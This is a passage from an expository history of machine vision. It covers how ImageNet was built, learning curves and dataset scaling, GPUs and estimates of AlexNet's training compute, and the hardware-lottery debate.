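Vision transformers assume less about images than convolutional networks do, and convolutional networks assume less than hand-designed features. Methods that assume less need more training examples to do well, but they may end up more accurate. So how good neural networks looked depended partly on the size of the available datasets.

### Overfitting and built-in assumptions

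Overfitting, or memorising the training examples, is easiest to see in a model much simpler than a network. Suppose a researcher has ten measurements that lie roughly along a straight line, each with a small random error. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through all ten points and has to average out the errors. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, but it swings up and down between them to do so. It therefore predicts new measurements badly, even though its training error is zero.

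With 10,000 measurements, the data constrain the polynomial enough that it predicts about as well as the line. If the true relationship is curved, the polynomial predicts better, because a straight line can't fit a curve no matter how much data is available. Assuming a straight line therefore helps mainly when data is scarce.

SIFT and similar features are like the straight line. Their designers decided that the directions of edges matter but their exact positions mostly don't, so the program doesn't have to learn this from examples. A convolutional network starts with the weaker assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting elsewhere, and it has to learn nearly everything else.

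AlexNet's designers roughly calculated how much information their labels carried. A label that picks out one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), so 1.2 million images supply about 12 million bits, or 0.2 bits for each of the network's 60 million parameters. The same calculation for LeNet-5, a 1998 digit reader with about 60,000 parameters, trained on 60,000 digits in ten categories, gives 3.3 bits per parameter. Parameter counts are a crude measure of flexibility, but by that measure AlexNet had much less data for its size than LeNet-5, which is why it needed dropout.

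The network also needed augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Krizhevsky and his co-authors scaled every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels. Each time they used one in training, a program cut out a random 224-by-224 window and sometimes mirrored it, which gives about 2,000 versions of each photograph. The program also shifted the colours slightly, much as a change in lighting would, and this shift lowered the top-1 error by more than one percentage point. Without the cropping, overfitting would have forced the team to use a much smaller network.

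A network learns far less from 2,000 altered versions of one photograph than from 2,000 different photographs. Another crop of the same fox teaches it that the fox's position doesn't matter, but nothing about how foxes differ. The researcher also has to know which changes keep the label correct. Mirroring a photograph of a fox does, but mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d". Augmentation is therefore another way to build an assumption into a network, through its training examples instead of its layout.

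### How ImageNet was made

When Fei-Fei Li started on ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, most people in her field were trying to improve their models and paid little attention to data. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, explain that her team bet on data instead, because even the best method would fail if the examples it learned from didn't reflect the variety of the real world. The team took its sense of scale from an estimate in psychology that a six-year-old has seen about 3,000 kinds of object and has learned enough from them to tell apart 30,000 more.

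The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. A husky, for example, is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a carnivore. Each group has a single meaning, so a river bank and a savings bank are in separate groups.

To collect pictures for each ImageNet category, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) then used a program to send the category's WordNet terms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the program also sent longer queries, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. These searches produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category.

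Most of the candidates were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the typical accuracy of image search at about 10%. In slides from a 2010 talk, Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, gave an average of 26% for mammals, ranging from 80% for bottlenose dolphins to 4% for walruses and even less for some obscure animals. People therefore had to check the pictures, and Li estimated how long that would take:

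40,000 categories × 10,000 images × 3 checks ÷ 2 images per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years.

This assumes one person who never sleeps. At eight hours a day, the work would take 57 years.

The team first hired Princeton undergraduates, who were too slow. It then considered letting a program do part of the sorting, but rejected the plan because a dataset sorted by machine can only be as good as the best programs of its day (Li and Deng, 2017, *Where have we been?*). The team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could do small tasks for pay. Workers saw a page of candidate pictures with a definition and clicked on those that showed the object. Some didn't read the definition or misread it (one WordNet sense of "keyboard" is a board with hooks for keys), so the team added a quiz.

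Several workers judged each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. At least ten people first voted on a sample of pictures from each category. The team used their answers to calculate how likely a picture was to belong to the category after a given set of votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining picture until this probability passed a set threshold.

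An independent group then checked samples from the mammal and vehicle categories and found 99.7% of the pictures correct. The contest organisers report the same rate in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, with five errors in 1,500 test images.

ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped build it. A university group could hardly have done this ten years earlier, because the work depended on cheap digital cameras, photo-sharing sites (Flickr alone held about 3 billion photographs by 2009) and Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Cheap electronics therefore helped supply the data as well as the computing power, although the hardware hypothesis concerns only computation.

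### How it compared with earlier datasets

| Dataset | Images | Categories | Average per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (2003) | 9,146 | 101 | about 90 |
| PASCAL VOC (2012 edition) | 21,738 | 20 | about 1,090 |
| CIFAR-10 (2009) | 60,000 | 10 | 6,000 |
| MNIST (1998) | 70,000 | 10 | 7,000 |
| ImageNet contest (2012) | 1,431,167 | 1,000 | about 1,430 |
| Full ImageNet (2014) | 14,197,122 | 21,841 | 650 |

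ImageNet added full-sized photographs of far more kinds of things than MNIST or CIFAR-10 covered, though it had fewer images per category. Its photographs averaged about 400 by 350 pixels, while MNIST's digits are 28 by 28 and CIFAR-10's photographs are 32 by 32.

Larger datasets probably helped neural networks more than they helped SVMs. In a convolutional network, every training photograph adjusts the same filters, so a picture of a teapot can improve the edge and texture detectors that the network also uses to recognize foxes. An SVM uses fixed features, which additional pictures can't improve.

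Large numbers of images were available even earlier. In 2008 researchers at MIT and New York University released 80 million images of 32 by 32 pixels, collected by searching for WordNet nouns. Nobody had checked them, and Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 25% matched their nouns. They also tested a simple method that matches a picture to the most similar examples in ImageNet, and it worked better with the checked images than with the raw search results.

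In a small dataset, the background could also reveal which object was in the image. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, recall that fish were easy to detect in Caltech-101 because no other objects had water behind them. A method could score well on fish by detecting the water alone.

Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, argue that a different bias favoured networks. They found that most photographs in two popular datasets, PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, have short exposures and a limited range of sensor settings. Several older hand-designed feature detectors work badly under those conditions, whereas networks had trained on pictures of that kind. The argument is fair for those detectors, but the experiments did not include ImageNet, and the feature-based contest entries had fitted their dictionaries and SVM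 weights to the contest's own photographs. Camera settings therefore probably do not explain much of a ten-point gap.

### When learning curves cross

A learning curve plots a method's error against the number of training examples, N. Many such curves roughly follow the formula

error = a · N^(−b) + c.

The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent b sets how fast the error falls towards c as the data grows, and a sets how far above c the error starts.

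Take two imaginary methods with the same exponent, b = 1/3. The first relies on strong built-in assumptions, so it starts low but has a high floor. The second is flexible, so it starts high and has a low floor:

built-in: 2 · N^(−1/3) + 0.24  
flexible: 10 · N^(−1/3) + 0.04

The curves cross where the two errors are equal, which is when 8 · N^(−1/3) = 0.20. The cube root of N is then 40, so N is 64,000.

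| Training examples | Built-in assumptions | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 34% | 54% |
| 27,000 | 31% | 37% |
| 64,000 | 29% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | 14% |

A researcher with 8,000 images, about the size of Caltech-101, would find that the flexible method did 20 points worse than the other and would have good reason to drop it. With a million images, the flexible method makes only slightly more than half as many errors as the other. To estimate where the two curves cross, the researcher would need accurate results at three or more dataset sizes, because each curve has three unknowns.

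Better methods also move the crossing point. If a technique such as dropout lowers the value of *a* for the flexible method from 10 to 8, the curves cross at 27,000 examples instead of 64,000. A modest improvement in training can therefore cut the data needed to reach the crossing point by more than half.

Real networks show a similar pattern. In 2019 Xiaohua Zhai and colleagues at Google trained a 50-layer ResNet on small parts of the contest's training set. Its top-5 error was 51.6% with 1% of the images, or 13 per category, and 19.6% with 10%. The best hand-designed entry of 2012 had an error of 26.2% using all the images, so a modern network needed between 13,000 and 128,000 images to overtake it. Caltech-101 and PASCAL VOC, the main tests of object recognition before ImageNet, each had about 13,000 images or fewer.

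### Measured learning curves

Language researchers had already seen how misleading small datasets could be. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, pointed out that their field usually compared methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. They chose the task of picking the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". This task needs no hand labelling because the word used in edited text is almost always the correct answer.

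Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news articles, scientific abstracts and other sources, and trained four kinds of program on increasing amounts of it. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in text. Going from a million words to a billion helped each program more than switching to a different one, and some programs changed rank as the amount of text grew. They suggested that the field might do better to spend more of its money on collecting text and less on refining methods.

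Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, found that the ranking of two image classifiers reversed as the number of categories grew. On sets of 200 categories, a linear SVM was about ten points more accurate than a nearest-neighbour program, which copies the labels of the most similar training images. On 7,000 to 10,000 categories, the nearest-neighbour program was ahead by half a point. That is a relative gain of 11 to 16%, because every method did badly at this scale (the best one, a more elaborate SVM, was right 6.4% of the time). The experiment increased the number of categories but not the number of images per category, so it did not measure a learning curve. But it showed that a ranking based on a few hundred categories might not hold at the scale of ImageNet.

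In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how the error of deep networks changed with the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they took random subsets of the training data, each about twice as large as the one before. They trained networks of several sizes on every subset and kept the best result for each. Above a minimum subset size, the error fell along a smooth power law, as in the formula above.

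The exponents differed a lot between tasks. For images and speech, b was about 0.3, so doubling the data cut the error by about 19%, and halving the error took ten times the data. For word-by-word language models, b was about 0.07, and halving the error would take roughly 20,000 times the data. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but hardly changed its slope. If that holds generally, a better design gives the same benefit as multiplying the dataset by some fixed factor, and neither can permanently replace the other.

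In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained networks on 300 million web images, far more than ImageNet contained. A program had given the images 375 million labels from about 18,000 categories, and the researchers estimated that a fifth of the labels were wrong. A 101-layer ResNet trained only on ImageNet reached 77.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, and pretraining it on the web images raised this to 79.2%. Pretraining on the web images instead of ImageNet also raised the score on a test of locating objects from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. Each tenfold increase in images brought roughly the same gain, a finding that Li and Deng quoted in their talk that year. Larger networks gained more than small ones.

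The extra images helped a little despite their noisy labels. Training on more than 200 times as many images cut the top-1 error by 1.7 points, whereas adding residual connections to a 34-layer network had cut it by 3.5 points with no new images.

### Training without hand labels

Since then, researchers have found ways to train networks on images that nobody labelled for the purpose, such as web images that come with captions. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a system called CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and the text belong together, and different when they don't. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a fox" and picks the closest. Its first guess was right on 76.2% of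 ImageNet's test pictures, about the same as the original 50-layer ResNet, although CLIP had used none of the contest's 1.28 million labelled training images. In 2025 Meta's Perception Encoder, trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, reached 85.4% in the same way.

Other systems learn from images without text. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, has about 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. Its training uses the idea behind augmentation: the network learns to represent different crops of the same picture in the same way. Researchers then freeze the network and use ImageNet's labels to train a single layer on top of it, which only attaches names to distinctions the network has already learned. This gives a top-1 accuracy of 88.4%.

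Such systems can learn from very few labels. In 2020 Ting Chen and colleagues at Google pretrained a large network on the contest's images without labels, then trained it further with labels for 1% of them, 13 per category. The network's top-5 error was 14.2%, lower than that of AlexNet, which was trained with 100 times as many labels.

Speech recognition followed the same course. In 2020 Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook trained a network called wav2vec 2.0 to fill in hidden stretches of sound in 53,000 hours of audiobook recordings. After further training on only ten minutes of transcribed speech, and with a separate language model to help choose the words, it got 4.8% of words wrong on a standard test of clearly read English. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, from November 2025, scaled this approach up to 7 billion parameters and 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, but it also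 needed about 120,000 hours of transcribed speech. It transcribes more than 1,600 languages, and in 78% of them it gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied the labour for ImageNet, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. AI companies still pay for human judgement, but The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026) describes a shift to specialised firms that employ vetted experts for difficult cases.

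Hand labels therefore turned out to be replaceable, but replacing them took far more images and computing power. DINOv3 used over 1,300 times as many images as AlexNet. The methods and computing power for this did not exist in 2012, so paying people to check a million photographs was by far the easier way to train a good network.

### Was data the real bottleneck?

Lack of data was not the only obstacle to better recognition. If it had been, ImageNet should have brought improvement soon after its release in 2009, whatever method people used. But contestants in 2010 and 2011 had as many training images as AlexNet did, and the winners, both SVMs, made only modest progress. With their fixed features, these entries were probably close to the lowest error rate they could reach. According to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right and the dataset was too much for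 most algorithms.

Extra data also did little for AlexNet. Its designers pretrained one version, with an additional layer, on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. That version had a top-5 error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a single network trained only on the contest's images. The much larger improvements of the next three years came without any new training images. Li and Deng noted in 2017 that most researchers still pretrained on the contest's million images and didn't use the other 14 million.

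For older tests, the data had existed for years before results improved. Cireşan's 2010 record on MNIST used the same 60,000 digits as LeNet-5. Texas Instruments recorded the Switchboard calls in 1990 and 1991, two decades before deep networks were trained on them. A shortage of data therefore can't explain the timing of the jump in speech recognition.

In object recognition, by contrast, the 2012 result required a large labelled dataset. Even with 1.2 million images, AlexNet's type of network needed dropout to beat hand-designed features, and with a few tens of thousands it would almost certainly have lost. Zhai's experiment suggests that a tenth of the dataset would have been enough with the methods of a few years later. But the contest's images were available from 2010, and a network that learned from them in under a week did not appear until 2012, so something other than data caused the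 two-year delay.

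## What faster hardware contributed

From 2010, contestants could download ImageNet's training images, but few had a computer that could train a large network on a million photographs in a reasonable time. AlexNet's designers used two Nvidia GPUs sold for video games. The amount of arithmetic the training took, and the time other machines would have needed for it, help show how much the GPUs contributed.

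### Why GPUs suit neural networks

A layer's arithmetic amounts to multiplying two tables of numbers. Table W holds the layer's weights, with one row per unit, and table X holds its inputs, with one column per image in the batch. The program multiplies a row of W by a column of X, number by number, and adds up the products to get one unit's total for one image. Doing this for every row and every column gives the matrix product WX, which contains every unit's total for every image in the batch.

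AlexNet's second fully connected layer has 4,096 units, each with 4,096 inputs, and the network was trained on batches of 128 images. Calculating the layer's matrix product for one batch produces 524,288 entries and takes about 2.1 billion multiplications. No entry depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could calculate them all at once.

Backpropagation adds two more products of the same size. One combines the error signals with the weights to give the previous layer's error signals, and the other combines the error signals with the inputs to give the slope for each weight. Convolutional layers can be computed the same way if the program first copies each window of the image into its own column. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) points out that deep learning needs little besides these operations. A general-purpose processor, by contrast, has to run every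 kind of software.

In most software, each step depends on the result of the one before. General-purpose processors therefore have a few powerful cores, and much of the chip's area goes to control circuits and fast memory for recent results. A GPU computes the colours of millions of pixels with the same short program, so its designers use that area for arithmetic units instead. The GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, had 240 simple cores in 30 groups of eight.

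Memory speed matters as much as arithmetic speed. Fetching a weight from memory takes longer than multiplying by it, so a fast chip is idle most of the time unless it uses each weight many times. Processing images in batches of 128 lets the chip use each weight for 128 multiplications. The link between the graphics card and the rest of the computer is slower still, so programmers learned to keep all the weights on the card and send the training images in large blocks.

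Until 2007, researchers who wanted to use a GPU for anything but graphics had to write their calculations as graphics operations, for example by storing a neural network's weights as an image. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used this approach to run a neural network almost 20 times faster on a GPU, and by 2006 others had run small convolutional networks on GPUs. Nvidia announced CUDA in late 2006 and released it the following year. It let people program the company's GPUs in a language similar to C and included routines for multiplying matrices. CUDA greatly reduced the skill and patience needed to use the chips, though it did not make them faster.

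### How much computation AlexNet took

A simple rule gives the cost of training a network:

training compute ≈ 3 × forward-pass FLOP × examples × passes through the data.

The 3 stands for the three matrix products, one on the way forwards and two on the way back. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes this method and a second one based on running time. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.) A forward pass takes about two FLOP per connection, one multiplication and one addition. The layer sizes given in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* are enough to count AlexNet's connections:

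| Layer | Units | Connections per unit | Connections (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 290,400 | 363 | 105.4 |
| Convolutional 2 | 186,624 | 1,200 | 223.9 |
| Convolutional 3 | 64,896 | 2,304 | 149.5 |
| Convolutional 4 | 64,896 | 1,728 | 112.1 |
| Convolutional 5 | 43,264 | 1,728 | 74.8 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37.7 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 |

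The total is about 724 million connections, or 1.45 billion FLOP for each image. The convolutional layers, with only 4% of the parameters, do 92% of the arithmetic. The team made about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, so

3 × (1.45 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

This is slightly too high, by about 5%, because the first layer doesn't have to pass error signals back to the pixels.

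The running time provides a check. Each GTX 580 could do at most 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and two of them ran for five to six days, or about 475,000 seconds. No program keeps a chip fully busy. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* assumes from experience that GPUs reach 33% of their top speed in training, which gives

2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The two results agree to within 10%. The agreement is partly luck, because the 33% is a rule of thumb, but the cards could have done at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time.

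These figures are for one of the seven networks in the winning entry, and the team must also have made many trial runs that nobody counted. The whole project probably took at least ten times as much computation as training that one network.

### The same job in 1989

Yann LeCun's 1989 digit reader shows how fast a workstation of the time was in practice. It had 98,442 connections and learned from 9,840 digits in three days. If it made about 30 passes through the digits, the same rule gives 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or roughly 700,000 FLOP per second. Rounding this up to a million per second allows for better software.

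Suppose that someone had tried to train AlexNet on such a workstation, with the same images, the same number of passes and all the later improvements in method. The time needed is

(4.7 × 10¹⁷) / 10⁶ = 4.7 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 15,000 years.

A workstation ten times as fast would still have taken 1,500 years. The Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the day, could do about 2.7 billion FLOP per second at its peak, so it would have needed at least five and a half years. The scaled photographs would also have been hard to store, since they take up about 240 gigabytes, enough to fill several hundred disk drives of the time.

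In practice AlexNet's two cards did about 10¹² FLOP per second, a million times as many as the workstation. Dean's own experience led him to the same factor. As a student in 1990, he wrote a thesis on training a neural network with 64 processors at once, and he was convinced that this would be enough for more interesting problems. He now thinks that networks needed about a million times the computing power of that period, and that computers reached this level around 2008. Hinton's estimate that computers had been "thousands of times too slow" fits a machine from about 1999 better than one from 1989.

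By 2012, GPUs were no longer strictly necessary, because a rich company could use thousands of general-purpose processors at once. Training AlexNet on just one would have taken more than a year, assuming that one GPU card did the work of 40 processors, as in an experiment described below. In the summer of 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on frames from YouTube videos. Epoch AI puts that network's training compute at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet's. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, published a year later, calls the two options "scaling out" to many machines and "scaling up" with GPUs, and reports training a network of similar size to Google's on a few machines fitted with GPUs. So GPUs gave a university group, for about $1,000, the computing power that Google had got from a data centre.

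### Early experiments with GPUs

Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford made the first large measurements of how much GPUs could speed up the training of deep networks. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), they compared a GTX 280 with a good dual-core processor running well-optimised software. They timed how long each took to train, on a million examples, the kind of layer that researchers used for unsupervised pretraining at the time.

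For a layer with about 600,000 weights, the GPU was 12.9 times faster than the processor. For one with 45 million, it was 72.6 times faster, finishing in 29 minutes while the processor took almost 35 hours. The speed-up grew mainly because the processor became much less efficient on large layers. Between the second and third of the four sizes tested, the number of weights rose about ninefold, while the GPU's time rose by a factor of 7.5 and the processor's by a factor of 31. Bigger matrices also keep more of a GPU's cores busy, but this explains only a small part of the increase. For networks in which each unit received input from only a small patch of the image, the speed-up was about tenfold.

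Raina and colleagues could train a four-layer network with nearly 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. Earlier networks of this type had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. The experiments measured only time, so they don't show whether the larger networks recognised anything better.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) did measure errors in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, the study in which a plain network with old-fashioned units set a record on MNIST. They trained five networks of different sizes on a GTX 280, which ran backpropagation 40 times faster than their computer's main processor. The last column below multiplies the training time by 40 to estimate how long the processor would have taken.

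| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error | Time on the GPU | Time on the processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 4 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 5 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |
| 9 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 108 hours | 180 days |

A direct test of the claim that a lack of computing power held machine perception back would use an earlier period's methods and data and change only the computing power. This experiment comes close. The 60,000 digits dated from 1998, and the network was trained with the backpropagation of the 1980s, without even the momentum that Rumelhart and colleagues had used. The GPU did the same calculation as a processor, only faster. According to the researchers, processors had been at least 20 times slower when people first tried such networks on MNIST, and the best network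 would have taken about ten years to train on one of them.

The researchers did use one newer method, distorting the digits in a way that imitates the shaking of a hand. Other researchers had introduced this method in 2003, when a network with one hidden layer of 800 units, trained with such distortions, had an error rate of 0.70%. The drop from 0.70% to 0.35%, still a halving of the error, is therefore a better measure of what larger networks and longer training achieved.

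The record itself is less impressive than the comparison with 2003, because the best earlier result, 0.39%, amounted to only four more errors in 10,000 digits, a difference within the range of chance. But the earlier result came from a pretrained convolutional network, and many researchers had assumed that a plain deep network could not compete with such methods. In 2011 the same group reduced the error to 0.31% by averaging several plain networks (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011).

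Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their evidence is good for small images of digits, but it does not carry over easily to photographs, because a plain network has no shared weights. With AlexNet's input of 150,528 numbers, a first layer of 2,500 units like theirs would have had 376 million weights, over six times as many as all of AlexNet. No GPU of the time had the memory to train it comfortably, and a million photographs would not have been enough to prevent overfitting.

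AlexNet's designers also tested how extra hardware affected accuracy. A single card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, which limited the size of the network, so they split the network across two. The two-card network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than a single-card version with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, and it took slightly less time to train. The single-card version kept its fully connected layers at full size, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of the second card.

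### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

The training compute of vision systems has grown by many orders of magnitude since 1989. The figures below for the first two systems come from the rule for estimating training compute, assuming 30 passes through the data for the first and 20 for the second. The rest are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Year | System | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | LeCun's zip-code reader | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
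| 1998 | LeNet-5 | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| 2010 | Convolutional network for photographs of toys | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2014 | VGG16 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2020 | ViT-Huge (vision transformer) | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| 2021 | CLIP | 1.0 × 10²² |
| 2023 | ViT-22B (vision transformer) | 1.9 × 10²³ |

Training compute rose by a factor of about 2.7 million between LeCun's digit reader and AlexNet. Nearly all of this increase came from better hardware. AlexNet's two graphics cards were about 1.5 million times as fast in practice as the Sun workstation used to train the digit reader, and they ran for five and a half days instead of three. The cards also cost far less than a Sun workstation had in 1989, so the increase did not come from larger budgets.

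Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems from 1952 onwards. Before 2010, this compute doubled about every 20 months, about as fast as chips improved, which suggests that researchers were spending a roughly constant amount on each system. After 2010 it doubled about every six months, in vision as well as overall. The earlier rate is based on only 19 systems, and the study leaves out trial runs. Many of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, but errors of that size hardly affect a trend over so many orders of magnitude.

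The move to GPUs gave a large one-time gain in speed on top of the steady improvement in chips. At one doubling every 20 months, a 40-fold gain takes almost nine years. Without the video game market, a small research group might therefore have had to wait until about 2020 to train AlexNet in a week, although companies with large clusters could have done it much earlier.

After 2012, budgets began to matter more. ViT-22B, which came just over ten years after AlexNet, took about 400,000 times as much computation. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the computing power available for one euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. Even if that pace had continued, larger budgets would have to account for a factor of at least 400. Epoch AI finds that training compute for notable AI systems of all kinds has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.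 According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training compute for the largest systems since 2018 has probably grown mainly because developers used more chips at once.

The ImageNet contest years fall in between. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, training compute rose about 21-fold in just over three years. If computing became cheaper at the same rate of 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, cheaper chips would account for a factor of four to nine, and larger budgets would account for the rest.

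More computation did not always bring a better score. GoogLeNet beat the entry from VGG16's designers in the 2014 contest with about an eighth of VGG16's training compute. ResNet-152 made fewer errors than the network that had first passed the human annotator's score ten months earlier, and used less than half as much training compute.

Since 2020, systems that handle only images have fallen behind the largest systems, which now learn from text and images together. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these, xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a billion times AlexNet's training compute, but much of it went into text, so it does not measure the compute needed to recognise images.

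CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2022 that costs, the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would soon slow this growth in compute, and that a slowdown might already have begun. The warning referred to an earlier estimate that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, a pace nobody has kept up. But compute still grew more than fourfold a year between GPT-3, the large language model of 2020, and Grok 4, which used about 1,600 times as much.

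### The hardware lottery

The speed of GPUs may also have influenced which methods researchers came to regard as good. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She treats neural networks as the clearest example of an idea that lost out at first because it didn't suit the available hardware, then succeeded once suitable hardware existed.

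In her account, most of the necessary methods existed by 1989, but general-purpose processors were badly suited to them. Data had to travel between processor and memory through a single narrow channel, so large matrix products were slow. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but these chips had few buyers to cover their development costs and soon had to compete with a new generation of ordinary chips. Meanwhile, AI researchers mostly programmed in LISP and Prolog, languages designed for logic, which made rule-based systems easy to build and neural networks awkward to build. GPUs then improved for many years, funded by sales to people who played games, and they happened to be good at the matrix calculations that neural networks require.

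Hooker fears that the hardware lottery now favours established methods even more. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers build for methods that already have many users. Her main example is the capsule network, introduced in 2017, in which small groups of units represent an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. Two Google researchers found in 2019 that its unusual operations worked reasonably well on ordinary processors but ran slowly on chips designed for large matrix products. This makes capsule networks hard to test at the scale where the strengths of convolutional networks became clear.

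Hardware shaped part of AlexNet's design. Exchanging data between its two graphics cards took time, so the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers take input only from filters on the same card. Each time the team trained the network, the first-layer filters on one card came to respond mostly to colour and those on the other mostly to patterns without colour. Later designers had cards with more memory and dropped the restriction on connections between layers.

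Critics of the lottery argument reply that it overstates how arbitrary successful methods are. They argue that flexible layered networks that learn from large amounts of data are a general solution to perception, one that brains also use, and that engineers adapt this solution to the machines they have. Artificial networks are dense, meaning that every unit has a weight for every input, because GPUs work best with dense matrices. Researchers can often remove a large share of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the density suits the chip more than the task. If the critics are right, a different chip would have led to networks that look different but learn in much the same way.

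History supports this reply in some respects. Researchers developed backpropagation and convolutional networks long before anyone used a GPU for them, so the chips did not inspire the ideas. Another group had also trained SVMs on GPUs by 2008, but faster training could not help SVMs much because their hand-designed features stayed the same. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer from Thinking Machines, also fits Hooker's argument poorly. She lists it among machines designed for logic programming and poorly suited to networks, but one of its builders had networks in mind and found it far too slow, which suggests that the problem was a lack of speed more than the wrong kind of machine.

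The reply is also weak, because almost any method that succeeds can look like a general principle afterwards. To test it, someone would have to give a very different method, such as capsule networks, its own chips and a comparable budget, and nobody has done so. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that GPUs influenced the details of the winning networks and probably decided when they won, but that networks beat SVMs because they could use extra computation to learn better features.

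Hooker's argument means that FLOP per second is an incomplete measure of computing power for the hardware hypothesis. Cireşan's program, for example, adjusted the weights after every image, so it used each weight only briefly before fetching the next. His team counted more than 10¹⁵ weight updates for a trained network. At six FLOP per update, that is at least 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in 115 hours, so the GTX 280 ran at only about 2% of its top speed. AlexNet's cards, working on batches of 128 images, reached about 30%.

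## Separating the effects of methods, data and compute

Chips, datasets and training methods all improved between 1989 and 2012 and have kept improving since, so comparing an old system with a new one shows only their combined effect. To measure each effect separately, researchers have rerun old programs with one thing changed, or fitted statistical models to the published results of many systems.

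### Effective compute

Most of these studies express better methods as an equivalent amount of extra computing power:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency factor.

Physical compute is the FLOP count. The efficiency factor is the compute that the methods of a chosen reference year would have needed for the same result, divided by the compute actually used. If a network reaches some accuracy with 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the methods of 2012 would have needed 4 × 10¹⁷, its efficiency factor is 40.

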